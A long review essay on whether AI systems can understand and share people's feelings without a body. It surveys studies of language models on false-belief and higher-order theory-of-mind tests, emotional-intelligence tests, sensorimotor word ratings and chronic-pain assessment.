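Montemayor and colleagues put more weight on motivation, arguing that an AI has no intention to help and so can help only by accident. But a smoke alarm has no intentions either, and it doesn't go off by accident when there is smoke. Designers can make a system reliably helpful whether or not it cares, though it may lack a reason to keep helping in situations they didn't foresee. Real concern for the patient would matter most in those situations.

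Some researchers think their objection would apply even to a conscious machine, because it would lack the social and emotional motivation behind human attention. If so, the obstacle is the missing motive rather than the missing body or feelings, and they don't show that a machine could never have such a motive. An AI's concern for others wouldn't be fake just because training produced it, since evolution and upbringing shaped human concern too. Experiments would have to show whether having needs of its own would give an AI this motive.

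### What the recipient gets

Montemayor and colleagues' most practical argument is about how patients respond to a doctor's empathy. A patient may mention anxiously that her headache "just kept coming back" and say no more until she senses that the doctor has noticed her worry. The researchers cite evidence that patients reveal more to doctors who seem attuned to them, are more likely to follow treatment if they think the doctor is genuinely worried, and cope better with a cancer diagnosis if they sense empathy.

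All three benefits depend on what the patient perceives, so an AI could presumably provide them if she believed it was a worried human. Montemayor and colleagues reply that this would be deception, and conclude that empathic AI is "either impossible or unethical". They don't expect a patient who knows she is talking to an AI to benefit in the same way. But they acknowledge that this needs testing, so it is not an obstacle in principle.

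Some of that testing has begun. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent experiments, reports that people rate messages written by AI as more empathic than messages written by humans, but rate a message as less empathic if they think an AI wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies written by AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as written by a human. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the participant's feelings or caring about the participant. This fits the idea that people doubt an AI's feelings and concern more than its understanding. The studies measured ratings and emotions, but not whether anyone followed a treatment or recovered.

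The preference for humans has limits. In an experiment described in Nautilus' *Your Chatbot “Friend” Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025), only 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human's reply instead of getting a chatbot's immediately.

Perry thinks people value empathy partly because it requires some sacrifice. A friend who listens for an evening could have done something else, so her attention shows that she thinks the other person is important. A chatbot would respond just as warmly to anyone. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that human empathy changes what people expect from a relationship, including how close it will be and whether the other person will be there in future.

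In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) object that people's attitudes to AI can change and don't determine what it can do. A parent's empathy has value even if the child doubts that it is genuine. They cite an experiment in which participants found an AI more empathetic if researchers had told them its motives were caring. They also imagine an AI that treats one person as more important than anyone else, which would answer the complaint that a chatbot responds the same way to everybody.

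They are right that a recipient's opinion can't settle whether an AI feels or cares. But Perry's claim is partly about what the recipient gets, which does depend on what the recipient believes. Telling people that an AI has caring motives may improve their ratings of it without making it more likely to support them later. An AI devoted to one person would be a better answer if the devotion were real and lasting, and not a setting its developer could change.

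Perry's argument also has less to do with bodies than it might seem. A friend's attention is valuable as a signal of care because she has only so much of it to give. A celebrity has a body, but if an assistant signs thousands of sympathy cards for him, the cards are little evidence of whom he cares for. A friend can also hold someone's hand, which does require a body.

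## How well do current language models infer what people believe and intend?

If an AI needed a body to understand others, it should have trouble working out what they believe and intend. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have tested models on beliefs more than on any other mental state, mostly with stories in which a character misses something important.

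### A false-belief story and a small change to it

One standard story has the same plot as the Sally–Anne test. Adu puts a flower in a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower to a suitcase and leaves for a swimming class. The question is where Adu will look for the flower when he comes back.

The right answer is the chest. To reach it by reasoning, a reader has to notice that Adu was away when the flower was moved, infer that he still believes it is where he last saw it, and predict that he will act on this false belief. But a language model could also have learned from many similar stories that the answer is usually the first hiding place.

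Altered stories can separate the two possibilities. In one from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), Adu puts a flower *on* the chest, and Lin moves it *onto* the suitcase. Adu can see the flower when he walks in, so the expected answer is the suitcase. A model that only recognises the familiar pattern will still answer "the chest".

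### Early successes and failures

Michal Kosinski tested eleven models on 40 newly written false-belief tasks. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight versions of it right, including some in which the character knew the truth. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on several tests, including one of false belief.

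Tomer Ullman showed that a small change to a story could undo such success. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a story in which someone finds a bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, and so expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person would know what was inside.

### Models that reason before answering

De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They also tested Claude with this reasoning turned off. Every model did almost perfectly on the standard false-belief stories.

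The researchers then wrote new altered stories, because Ullman's had been public for years and could have been in the models' training data. Claude answered all ten questions about five of these stories correctly with reasoning, and seven without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable on questions they could already answer, and does not give them a new ability.

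All the models failed when the flower was on the chest. They also failed when it was in a transparent bag of water and then in an aquarium, although GPT-5 got partial credit. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people picture the room and immediately see that the flower is in plain view, and that a language model cannot do this as easily. If so, the models lack some of the knowledge people get through their senses.

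There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The same models did well on a story about a see-through shoebox when the story stated that "you can see what is inside". They could use information about what was visible, but did not infer it for themselves. The flower story is also somewhat ambiguous. It says Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and some people might expect him to look at the chest first. The researchers report no human answers for comparison.

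Another result suggests that some reasoning models too often treat people's beliefs as false. De Haan and colleagues cite scores on a reworded set of false-belief stories, which also included questions about characters whose beliefs were true. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief ones. A high score on false-belief questions alone can therefore be misleading.

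### Lies, jokes and sarcasm

The Strange Stories test covers intentions as well as beliefs. The person taking it has to explain why a character said something. The remark might be a lie, a joke, sarcasm or a double bluff, in which someone tells the truth expecting not to be believed.

Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, compared five models with people on an adapted version of a story-based test of inferring beliefs and intentions. The performance of smaller and earlier models depended heavily on how many clues the story contained, and irrelevant details sometimes misled these models. GPT-4o did about as well as people, even in the hardest conditions.

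In de Haan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered and explained every Strange Story correctly. Some other models had trouble with a story in which a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father walks in and says how clean it is. Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but decided that the father had not noticed the mess. That reading is possible, but odd to anyone who imagines the kitchen.

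### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

People also reason about what one person believes another person is thinking, as in "I think that you believe that she knows". Psychologists call the number of mental states in such a chain its order. Some count the thinker's own state, which makes this example third-order, while others leave it out and call the example second-order.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested orders two to six, counting the thinker's own mental state as one order. They wrote seven short stories about events such as a surprise or an affair, with true-or-false statements about what the characters thought and felt. More than 29,000 British people each judged one statement. GPT-4 got 89% right overall, compared with 90% for people. At the fifth order, people scored 98% and GPT-4 scored 82%,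 a statistically significant difference. At the sixth, GPT-4 scored 93% and people scored 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Street and colleagues scored the human answer to a statement as correct if most of the people who saw it answered correctly, so they compared GPT-4 with a majority vote rather than with a typical person. The GPT-4 data date from January 2024.

A more basic problem is that a question can mention many beliefs without requiring anyone to track them separately. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched someone move the cake, and knew that the others were watching, the answer is the cake's actual location.

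They therefore count the separate events a question depends on. For a question that names *k* people, they find the latest event that settles the first person's belief, then the latest event that settles what the first person thinks the second believes, and so on. If *s₁* to *sₖ* are those events, the question's effective order is the number of different events among them:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}| ≤ k

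Suppose Amy and Ben both see the cake on the table. Ben leaves, and Amy puts the cake in the fridge. Amy believes the cake is in the fridge because she moved it, but she believes Ben thinks it is on the table because they both saw it there. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" therefore has an effective order of two, compared with only one in the example with four witnesses.

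By this measure, only 2.5% of the supposedly fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, a popular test, were really fourth-order. None of the statements in Street and colleagues' test had an effective order above three, and the story often stated the nested belief outright. GPT-4's results at the highest orders are therefore weak evidence of higher-order reasoning.

You et al. wrote new stories in which each belief in the chain depends on a different event. In September 2026, they tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, without extended reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The order here does not count the thinker's own mental state.

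| Order | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 70 | 58 |
| 2 | 62 | 33 | 32 |
| 3 | 59 | 43 | 58 |
| 4 | 33 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | 36 | 22 | 12 |

The comparison with people is unfair because they saw only three of the stories and couldn't reread them while answering. Still, it suggests that people also fail at the fourth order. In tests by You and colleagues, turning on extended reasoning raised the four models' average accuracy from 20% to about 60% at the fourth order and from 22% to 58% at the fifth.

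The format of the question also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered 34% of the questions about the prose versions of the stories when it had to write its own answer, but 92% when it could choose from seven options. The options may have let it rule out wrong answers.

When two smaller models gave wrong answers, they often answered a simpler question, such as what Ben believes instead of what Amy thinks Ben believes. You et al. had models list who saw each event and who knew that they saw it, and a short computer program then worked out the answer. With extended reasoning, average accuracy rose to 83% on fourth-order beliefs and 86% on fifth-order beliefs. The models could usually record each event well enough but had more trouble following a long chain of beliefs.

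### Is there a causal model behind the answers?

A model can correctly answer questions about what people believe and intend without understanding why they act as they do. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes associative theory of mind, which links cues to likely behaviour, from causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour. Someone would need causal theory of mind to work out which belief to change in order to alter a person's behaviour.

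Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, define theory of mind as a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, given the drawbacks of those actions. The model should combine these factors systematically, work the same way in different situations, and use the same principles to predict an action as to infer the beliefs and desires behind it. It does not have to resemble the model humans use.

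In the first task, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside either one, but he has a belief about what each contains, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. Jason should choose the box because it is closer, unless he believes that it contains only fruit he dislikes and that the basket contains something he likes.

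Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o on all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Its answers were closer to those of a rule-based model that uses beliefs, desires and distance than to those of models that leave out one or more of these factors. This was an easy test, since the full rule-based model also chooses the box 85% of the time.

The second task has the same structure. A character at a foreign film festival can choose between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90 minutes. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture, and the character has beliefs about what type each one is. The earlier film corresponds to the box and the later one to the basket. If GPT-4o used the same causal model in both tasks, the correlations between its answers should be close to 1.

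| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| What the character would do | 0.48 |
| What the character believed | 0.78 |
| What the character liked | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and likes together | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. However, the two tasks aren't equivalent. Someone who likes only apples can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but someone who likes only action films can't watch just the action half of an action romance. They might sensibly wait 85 minutes for a pure action film, even though under the rule-based model they would see the mixed one. This difference affects only a minority of cases and probably doesn't explain correlations as low as 0.18.

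The third test avoids this problem because it compares GPT-4o's answers within a single task. Suppose GPT-4o gives a 90% chance that Jason will walk to the basket if he thinks the box contains only fruit he dislikes, and a 10% chance if he thinks it contains fruit he likes. Now suppose it learns that he walked to the basket. If the two beliefs were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives a 90% probability that he thought the box contained only fruit he dislikes:

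0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If GPT-4o instead answered 50%, its predictions and its inferences could not come from the same causal model. Muchovej and colleagues compared its predictions and inferences this way throughout both tasks. They also used a more lenient test, which required only that GPT-4o predict the action it was explaining from the beliefs and desires it had inferred. GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both tasks.

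These results are good evidence that GPT-4o did not use one consistent model of how minds work. Muchovej and colleagues avoided using human answers as the standard, so the results don't show how consistent ordinary people would be. They also tested an old model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and had it answer without reasoning first. They expected other models to do no better, but de Haan and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning could make a difference.

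### What does passing a test show?

Researchers who accept the same scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Models may have a general ability to reason about minds, they may have memorised familiar stories, or the tests may not require reasoning about minds.

Memorisation can't fully explain the models' success, because they have solved many newly written stories. But it does cause some errors. When Claude got the story about the flower on the chest wrong, it described the story in its reasoning summary as "a classic false belief task".

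There is stronger evidence that some tests don't require the ability they are supposed to measure. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the correct answer matched either the answer to a simpler question or the object's real final location. A model could get these right while ignoring most of the beliefs in the question.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues used the internal activity of two small models to identify both what a character believed and what was true. The models therefore represented the character's belief separately from the truth, which a simple form of self–other distinction requires.

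In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) investigated how language models solve false-belief tasks, mainly using Qwen2.5-14B. They compared false-belief stories with tasks such as false photographs, in which a photo shows where an object was before someone moved it. One group of the model's components tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another retrieves the answer. The model seems to detect such differences in a general way, since it does so even for photographs, which have no minds, though it may also have processes specific to beliefs.

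This is evidence against pure memorisation, but whether it is evidence of theory of mind depends on what the term requires. Street and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed whether a model must only match people's answers or also reach them in the same way. They think a different process can still count as a real ability if it is general and reliable enough. That standard is reasonable, and GPT-4o did not meet it in Muchovej and colleagues' tests.

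### From answering questions to using the answers

In most of these tests, the model reads a finished story in which it plays no part. In a conversation, it has to keep track of what people know while deciding what to say or do. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the ability tested by the stories literal theory of mind and the ability needed in conversation functional theory of mind, and reports that models that do well at the first don't always do well at the second.

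Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. Researchers can ask a model whether she knows the milk is sour, and whether she will buy it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked small models both kinds of question in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama-3.1-8B was right about what characters knew 99.4% of the time, but right about what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so the model probably often predicted behaviour as if the characters knew the truth. Its score rose to 63.2% when the researchers reminded it of the character's mental state, information it already had but didn't reliably use.

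Group conversations are harder to follow because people come and go. A 2026 LessWrong forum post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports a new run of FANToM, a test that uses such conversations. Its strictest score counts a conversation only if the model correctly answers every question about people's beliefs and knowledge. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% in the new run, compared with 87.5% for people in the original study.

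In one conversation, Nathaniel joined after someone had described volunteering in Ecuador, but Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that he had heard the story. Some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the test, however. In another conversation, a man seems to mistake a newcomer for a friend who had heard his story earlier. The official answer is that he thinks she doesn't know the story, but he might well think she does.

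*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can plan with other people's beliefs. In one task, five people had to fit five meetings into sixteen time slots, and some learned privately that a slot was no longer free. The model read everything and had to say what each person believed about everyone's calendar. Separately, it had to write the best plan each person could propose with the information they had. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 455 sets of beliefs right, but only 309 of the 455 plans.

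This doesn't necessarily mean that Claude failed to use the beliefs, because much of its difficulty was with scheduling. When the researchers supplied the correct beliefs, on a partly different set of cases, it still got only 77% to 85% of the plans right. Most of the planning questions also didn't test perspective-taking, since a plan based on the true calendars was the right answer for 466 of 485 proposals. In the other 19, a person's limited knowledge changed the right answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 19 right, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each.

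In Yin and colleagues' other task, agents looked for objects in a simulated house. The hardest beliefs to track were those that were out of date because an object had moved. Gemini got 94% of these right, GPT-6.1 Sol 88% and Claude 64%. Yet when the models directed the agents themselves, all three completed at least 37 of 40 household tasks. They could often succeed without tracking everyone's beliefs accurately, because they could send messages and look for missing objects.

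Some tests require a model to influence what someone else believes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) includes false-belief tasks of this kind. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 just under half the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about a third of the time. Two older versions of Claude almost never succeeded.

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) compared models with people on tasks that required them to act on what they and others knew. Models released before mid-2025 failed all of these tasks. More recent models did as well as people at tracking what others knew, but even the best failed to track their own knowledge unless they could reason in writing first. These controlled tasks don't show how well a model would follow a real person's beliefs over weeks of conversation.

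### What this means for the claim about bodies

Recent models often infer what people believe and intend, sometimes as well as humans do, though not consistently. These results are strong evidence against the claim that an AI without a body cannot understand others at all.

Most of the models' failures also have little to do with lacking a body. People struggle with long chains of beliefs too, and models improve with more reasoning or a better way to keep records. GPT-4o matched the rule-based model better when Jason had to walk across a room than when the filmgoer had to wait, although Muchovej and colleagues had thought that a system without a body might have trouble accounting for physical distance. The flower on the chest is the failure most likely to come from missing sensory experience. Even there, models seem to lack knowledge of what people can see, which they might learn from pictures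 or video without having a body to regulate.

Ackerman's results also don't fit the idea that models understand others by simulating them. If a model used its own mind to represent other people's, we would expect it to track its own knowledge at least as well as theirs. Prompts can still make models take someone's perspective in a simpler sense. Chen and colleagues describe a method inspired by simulation theory, in which a model first picks out the events a character knows about and then answers using only those. This improves its answers, though the method doesn't involve a body.

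Language may be enough to learn much of the ability to infer what people believe and intend. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues used 41 language models to test the theory that people learn to reason about mental states partly from language. According to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what characters would know, but patterns in language did not fully explain how people answered. People may also learn some of the ability in other ways, including by moving around and seeing that others have a different view.

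But a body should matter less for beliefs than for other mental states. Goldman's bodily kind of simulation mainly concerns actions, sensations and emotions, and Saxe found little evidence that people use simulation to attribute beliefs. A person's belief about a hidden object depends mostly on what they have seen and heard, and a story can include all of that. If a story describes a man who has burnt his arm, how much it hurts depends on his body as well as on what he knows. A model could answer every question about Adu's flower correctly and still be bad at judging that man's pain.

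## Do language models do worse on bodily feelings than on beliefs?

If understanding other people requires a body, language models should be worse at judging how sore, tired or cold someone is than at judging what that person believes. They should do worst when the person neither describes nor shows the feeling, because an observer then has to already know how such an experience usually feels.

Suppose a removal man called Marek shuts a van door on two of his fingers. He later rates the pain as 7 out of 10, and a model has to estimate that rating from one of three records of the accident.

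| What the model receives | If a body is necessary | If information is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A text message from Marek, saying that his fingers are throbbing and he feels sick | Poor estimate | Good estimate |
| A photograph of his face just after the accident | Poor estimate | Good estimate, if the model has learned what pain looks like |
| A silent video of the door closing on his hand, with his face out of view | Worst estimate | Depends on what the model has learned about such injuries |

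People who had never felt pain judged described injuries and pained faces much as others did, but they rated accidents as less painful when they could not see or hear the victim's reaction. If a language model showed the same pattern, the cause could be either its lack of a body or a lack of information. If the model only lacks information, giving it more should improve its estimates even though it still has no body.

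### Emotions in stories and photographs

Models do very well on written descriptions of emotional situations. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses which of five emotions Alfonso is most likely to feel. The best answer is relief. The models averaged 81% across the five tests, compared with 56% for people in the original studies of those tests.

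One of the tests uses longer stories that include bodily signs of emotion, such as a faster heartbeat or an urge to dance. Models scored 85% on it and people scored 67%. Models therefore don't seem to have much trouble with bodily signs that are described in writing.

However, the correct answers came from expert opinion or psychological theories, not from people in those situations reporting how they felt, and models were probably trained on a great deal of psychology. A high score shows that a model can identify how people typically react, which is not quite the same as working out what a particular person feels. Memorising the test items is a less likely explanation for the high scores, because ChatGPT-4 could also write new items. In studies with 467 people, its versions of the tests were about as difficult as the originals, and 88% of its scenarios did not closely resemble any original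 scenario.

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave 11 models one of the same tests. GPT-4o scored 80%, compared with 71% for 118 psychology students. Three models also tried to identify emotions from photographs of people's eyes. GPT-4o averaged 83%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, and master's students in Milan about 67%. Neither model had a body, so lacking one can't explain why Claude scored so much lower.

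Both studies used models from 2024 or January 2025, several generations behind those of late 2026. Newer models can probably still answer the written questions, and newer versions of Claude may do better with photographs.

### Asking a model about its own feelings

Williams and Rosman also gave the models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people rate their own emotional reactions to others. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, while psychology students averaged about 44. The researchers conclude that models have strong cognitive empathy but much weaker affective empathy than people.

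That conclusion may be true, but the questionnaire is poor evidence for it. A person rating how strongly other people's troubles affect her can recall times when she saw someone upset. Her memory may be unreliable, but it has some connection to what she felt. A model's answer depends on how its developer trained it to talk about itself and on the role the question prompts it to play. The researchers told the models to answer as if they were evaluating their own emotional experiences. Five of the 11 scored exactly zero, which looks more like a stock response than a measurement.

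If a developer retrained a model to claim strong feelings, its score could rise from 14 to 44 even if it treated people the same way. A low score could also be accurate, since a system that feels nothing should deny being upset by other people's troubles. But the questionnaire can't distinguish an accurate denial from one the model learned to give whether or not it was true.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study by Yu and colleagues in which GPT-4's answers to empathy questionnaires divided into cognitive and affective parts, as people's do, though it scored lower than people overall. Llama-3's answers did not divide this way. GPT-4 could have learned from human writing which of the questionnaire statements people tend to agree with together, so the structure of its answers is not evidence of feeling.

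### Words for sensations and movements

Some studies test what models know about sensation by asking them to rate words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, collected ratings of about 4,442 words from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The models rated, for example, how pleasant a word's meaning is and how much people experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso. The researchers compared these ratings with those of thousands of people.

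The study tested four models on several questions of each type. A model counted as matching people on a question if its ratings resembled an individual's about as closely as another person's did.

| Type of question | Comparisons in which a model matched people |
|---|---|
| Emotion, ease of imagining and other general qualities | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

This is roughly the pattern that embodied theories predict. But GPT-4 produced all six matches on the senses and movement, and one of them was for interoception, according to an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023). If models failed because they had no internal states to sense, questions about interoception should have been among the hardest for GPT-4, but it had more trouble with sounds and leg movements.

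Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may be hard for models either because people learn about it mainly by moving or because they seldom describe it in writing. Other results suggest that a lack of information explains at least some of the gap. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from pictures as well as text, and their biggest improvements over the text-only models were on questions related to sight. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so pictures may not explain all of its improvement.

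A more direct test is to give a model the missing information. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of words. They then compared how similar pairs of words were in the model's sensory and movement ratings with how similar they were in people's. On words in a separate evaluation set, the correlation between the two rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved on English ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

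GPT-4o-mini improved after training on ratings, even though it still had no body, as one would expect if it mainly lacked information. However, when Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers about the senses instead, its ratings improved much less. The model may have learned more about how people use a rating scale than about sensation. The training ratings also came from people, so the result does not show that a system could acquire this knowledge without help from anyone with a body.

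### What models leave out

A model can identify that a situation involves a bodily feeling and still leave it out of its answers. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested this with 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each noun. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting or a feeling of awe.

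The models mentioned emotions and internal states less often than people did and relied more on verbal associations. The researchers also checked whether each word prompted the same kinds of property in models as in people. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models did no better.

The models did much better when the researchers asked directly how strongly words relate to qualities such as emotion, touch and movement. The best correlation was 0.76, against an estimated human limit of 0.87, and larger models did improve on this test. The models therefore encoded much of the relevant information but did not use it as people do when they weren't asked about it directly. Similarly, a model might correctly answer that crushed fingers hurt, but overlook the pain when a user writes only that he has shut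 his hand in a door and needs to reschedule a delivery.

Chlapanis and colleagues think that more text alone may not solve this. But the training that turns a model into an assistant also seems to contribute, since versions without it were moderately closer to people, so a missing body is not the only possible cause. The task was also about abstract words, so it didn't measure how often models overlook a real person's pain.

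*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that inner bodily sensations are especially hard to learn from language because people cannot express them precisely. This is compatible with GPT-4's good ratings for interoception, because it is easy to learn that "hunger" refers to an inner sensation. Learning how hunger changes between the sixth and sixteenth hours without food takes more detail, which people may rarely write down.

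### Emotions inside a model

Researchers can also look for emotions in a model's internal activity. Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break down the activity of two small Gemma 3 models into many separate features, each active in only some contexts. They looked for features that became more active for words people had rated as more emotional, more social or more closely related to a sense. For most of these qualities, the best feature's activity had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings.

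Chlapanis and colleagues then forced some of these features to stay highly active while a model listed properties of words. When they turned up the feature for internal states, the model mentioned emotions and internal states more often. This suggests the feature affects what the model writes, though they treat the experiment only as a check on their method. Some features also responded to words outside their category, and both models came from the same family. They cite work by Sofroniew and colleagues that found patterns of activity for emotions in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

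These findings make it harder to argue that models only string words together, because the models contain organised information about emotions. But the findings don't show that a model feels anything. Raising the number a flight simulator stores for turbulence makes the horizon on the screen lurch, but the computer stays still. Similarly, a model could use a feature for grief to write about a grieving person without grieving.

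For a language model to share someone's distress, that distress would have to cause a state in the model that works like distress. Representing the person's distress would not be enough. Brain research faced a similar problem. The same regions responded to felt and observed pain, but Krishnan and colleagues found different patterns within them. With a language model, researchers would first have to establish that it has anything comparable to felt pain.

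### Movement from points of light

The worst results on bodily content come from tests that show people as moving dots. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 158 displays of one person and 70 of two people interacting, with actions such as sweeping a floor or shaking hands. Models chose from three descriptions of each display. GPT-5 chose the correct one 41% of the time for both kinds of display, compared with 33% for guessing. Two human participants got about 93% right.

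All four researchers also worked on the paper that argues for giving AI internal embodiment, and they attribute the failures partly to models having no bodily experience. The results from people born without arms give this explanation some support.

However, the researchers gave the models only eight consecutive frames from each clip, each only 128 pixels wide and high. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second, which is very little time to tell sweeping from mopping. The researchers acknowledge that so few frames may not contain enough information. The result shows that models in 2025 could not do this task with this input, but we can't tell from it how much of the failure came from having no body and how much from seeing so little. Kadambi and colleagues reported in their earlier argument that models had already improved at recognising still pictures of such figures, so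 the result may also be out of date.

### Pain in patients' own words

In *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain*, Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the version in which Marek describes his injury. In April 2024, they gave GPT-4 written accounts by 43 people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread chronic pain. GPT-4 rated the severity of each person's pain and suffering from 0 to 10, and how much the condition disrupted their life. A psychologist and a physiotherapist had already rated the same accounts.

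GPT-4's scores typically differed from the experts' by 1.2 points for severity and 1.4 for disruption, and tended to be slightly higher. The emergency nurses rated pain about a point and a half lower than their patients did. If the experts, who were rating texts, also underestimated pain, GPT-4's higher scores might have been closer to what the patients felt, but the study didn't compare them with patients' ratings of their own pain.

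GPT-4's scores were also less spread out than the experts'. This limits large errors but can hide patients who are much worse off than average. A better check is the patients' own questionnaire answers about how fibromyalgia had affected them in the past week. At GPT-4's default setting, its scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.43 to 0.49, so they moderately reflected which patients were more affected.

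Some patients had already rated their own pain in their accounts. GPT-4 gave one of them a severity score of 4, with the explanation that the pain had once been 8 or 9 but was now between 3 and 4. Because those numbers were in the account, GPT-4 needed to understand the text but not to imagine the pain.

Newer projects also rely on text. In *Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses*, Lee, You and Dildine (2026) used language models to look for catastrophic thinking about pain in texts by 91 adults with chronic pain. In *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives*, Zhang, Wilson and colleagues (2026) plan to use models to extract pain severity from clinical notes. Such work could be useful in hospitals, but it doesn't test whether a model can judge pain that nobody has described.

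### Replies that seem empathic

A reply can seem empathic without being accurate. If Marek describes his accident and a model replies, "That sounds awful. Can you move your fingers?", he may find the reply caring whether the model rates his pain a 3 or a 9. The Association for Psychological Science reports a proposal that researchers ask whether people feel understood or receive compassion, instead of whether AI provides "empathy".

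People's opinions of AI replies seem to depend on whether the suffering is bodily. In two experiments and an analysis of health app reviews, Carrilho, Costa Pinto and Shuqair found that people saw humans as more empathic than AI when the problem was physical pain or discomfort, but saw the two as similarly empathic when it was psychological distress. The researchers think people expect a caregiver to share the feeling when suffering is bodily, but judge responses to mental distress more by what the caregiver says.

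Users therefore seem to share the intuition that a body matters most for understanding bodily feelings, but that doesn't make it correct. An AI could estimate Marek's pain accurately and still seem cold to him because he knows it has no fingers, while a colleague who underestimates the pain by two points could seem warm.

Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on a medical forum were rated as more empathetic than physicians' answers. Many medical questions concern the body, so this result seems to conflict with Carrilho and colleagues' finding. Whether raters know who wrote a reply may explain the difference, because raters who don't know that an answer came from an AI have no reason to doubt that its author has a body. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, labeling replies as human raised their ratings across different language models, reply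 lengths and delays. People also consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement.

### The missing comparisons

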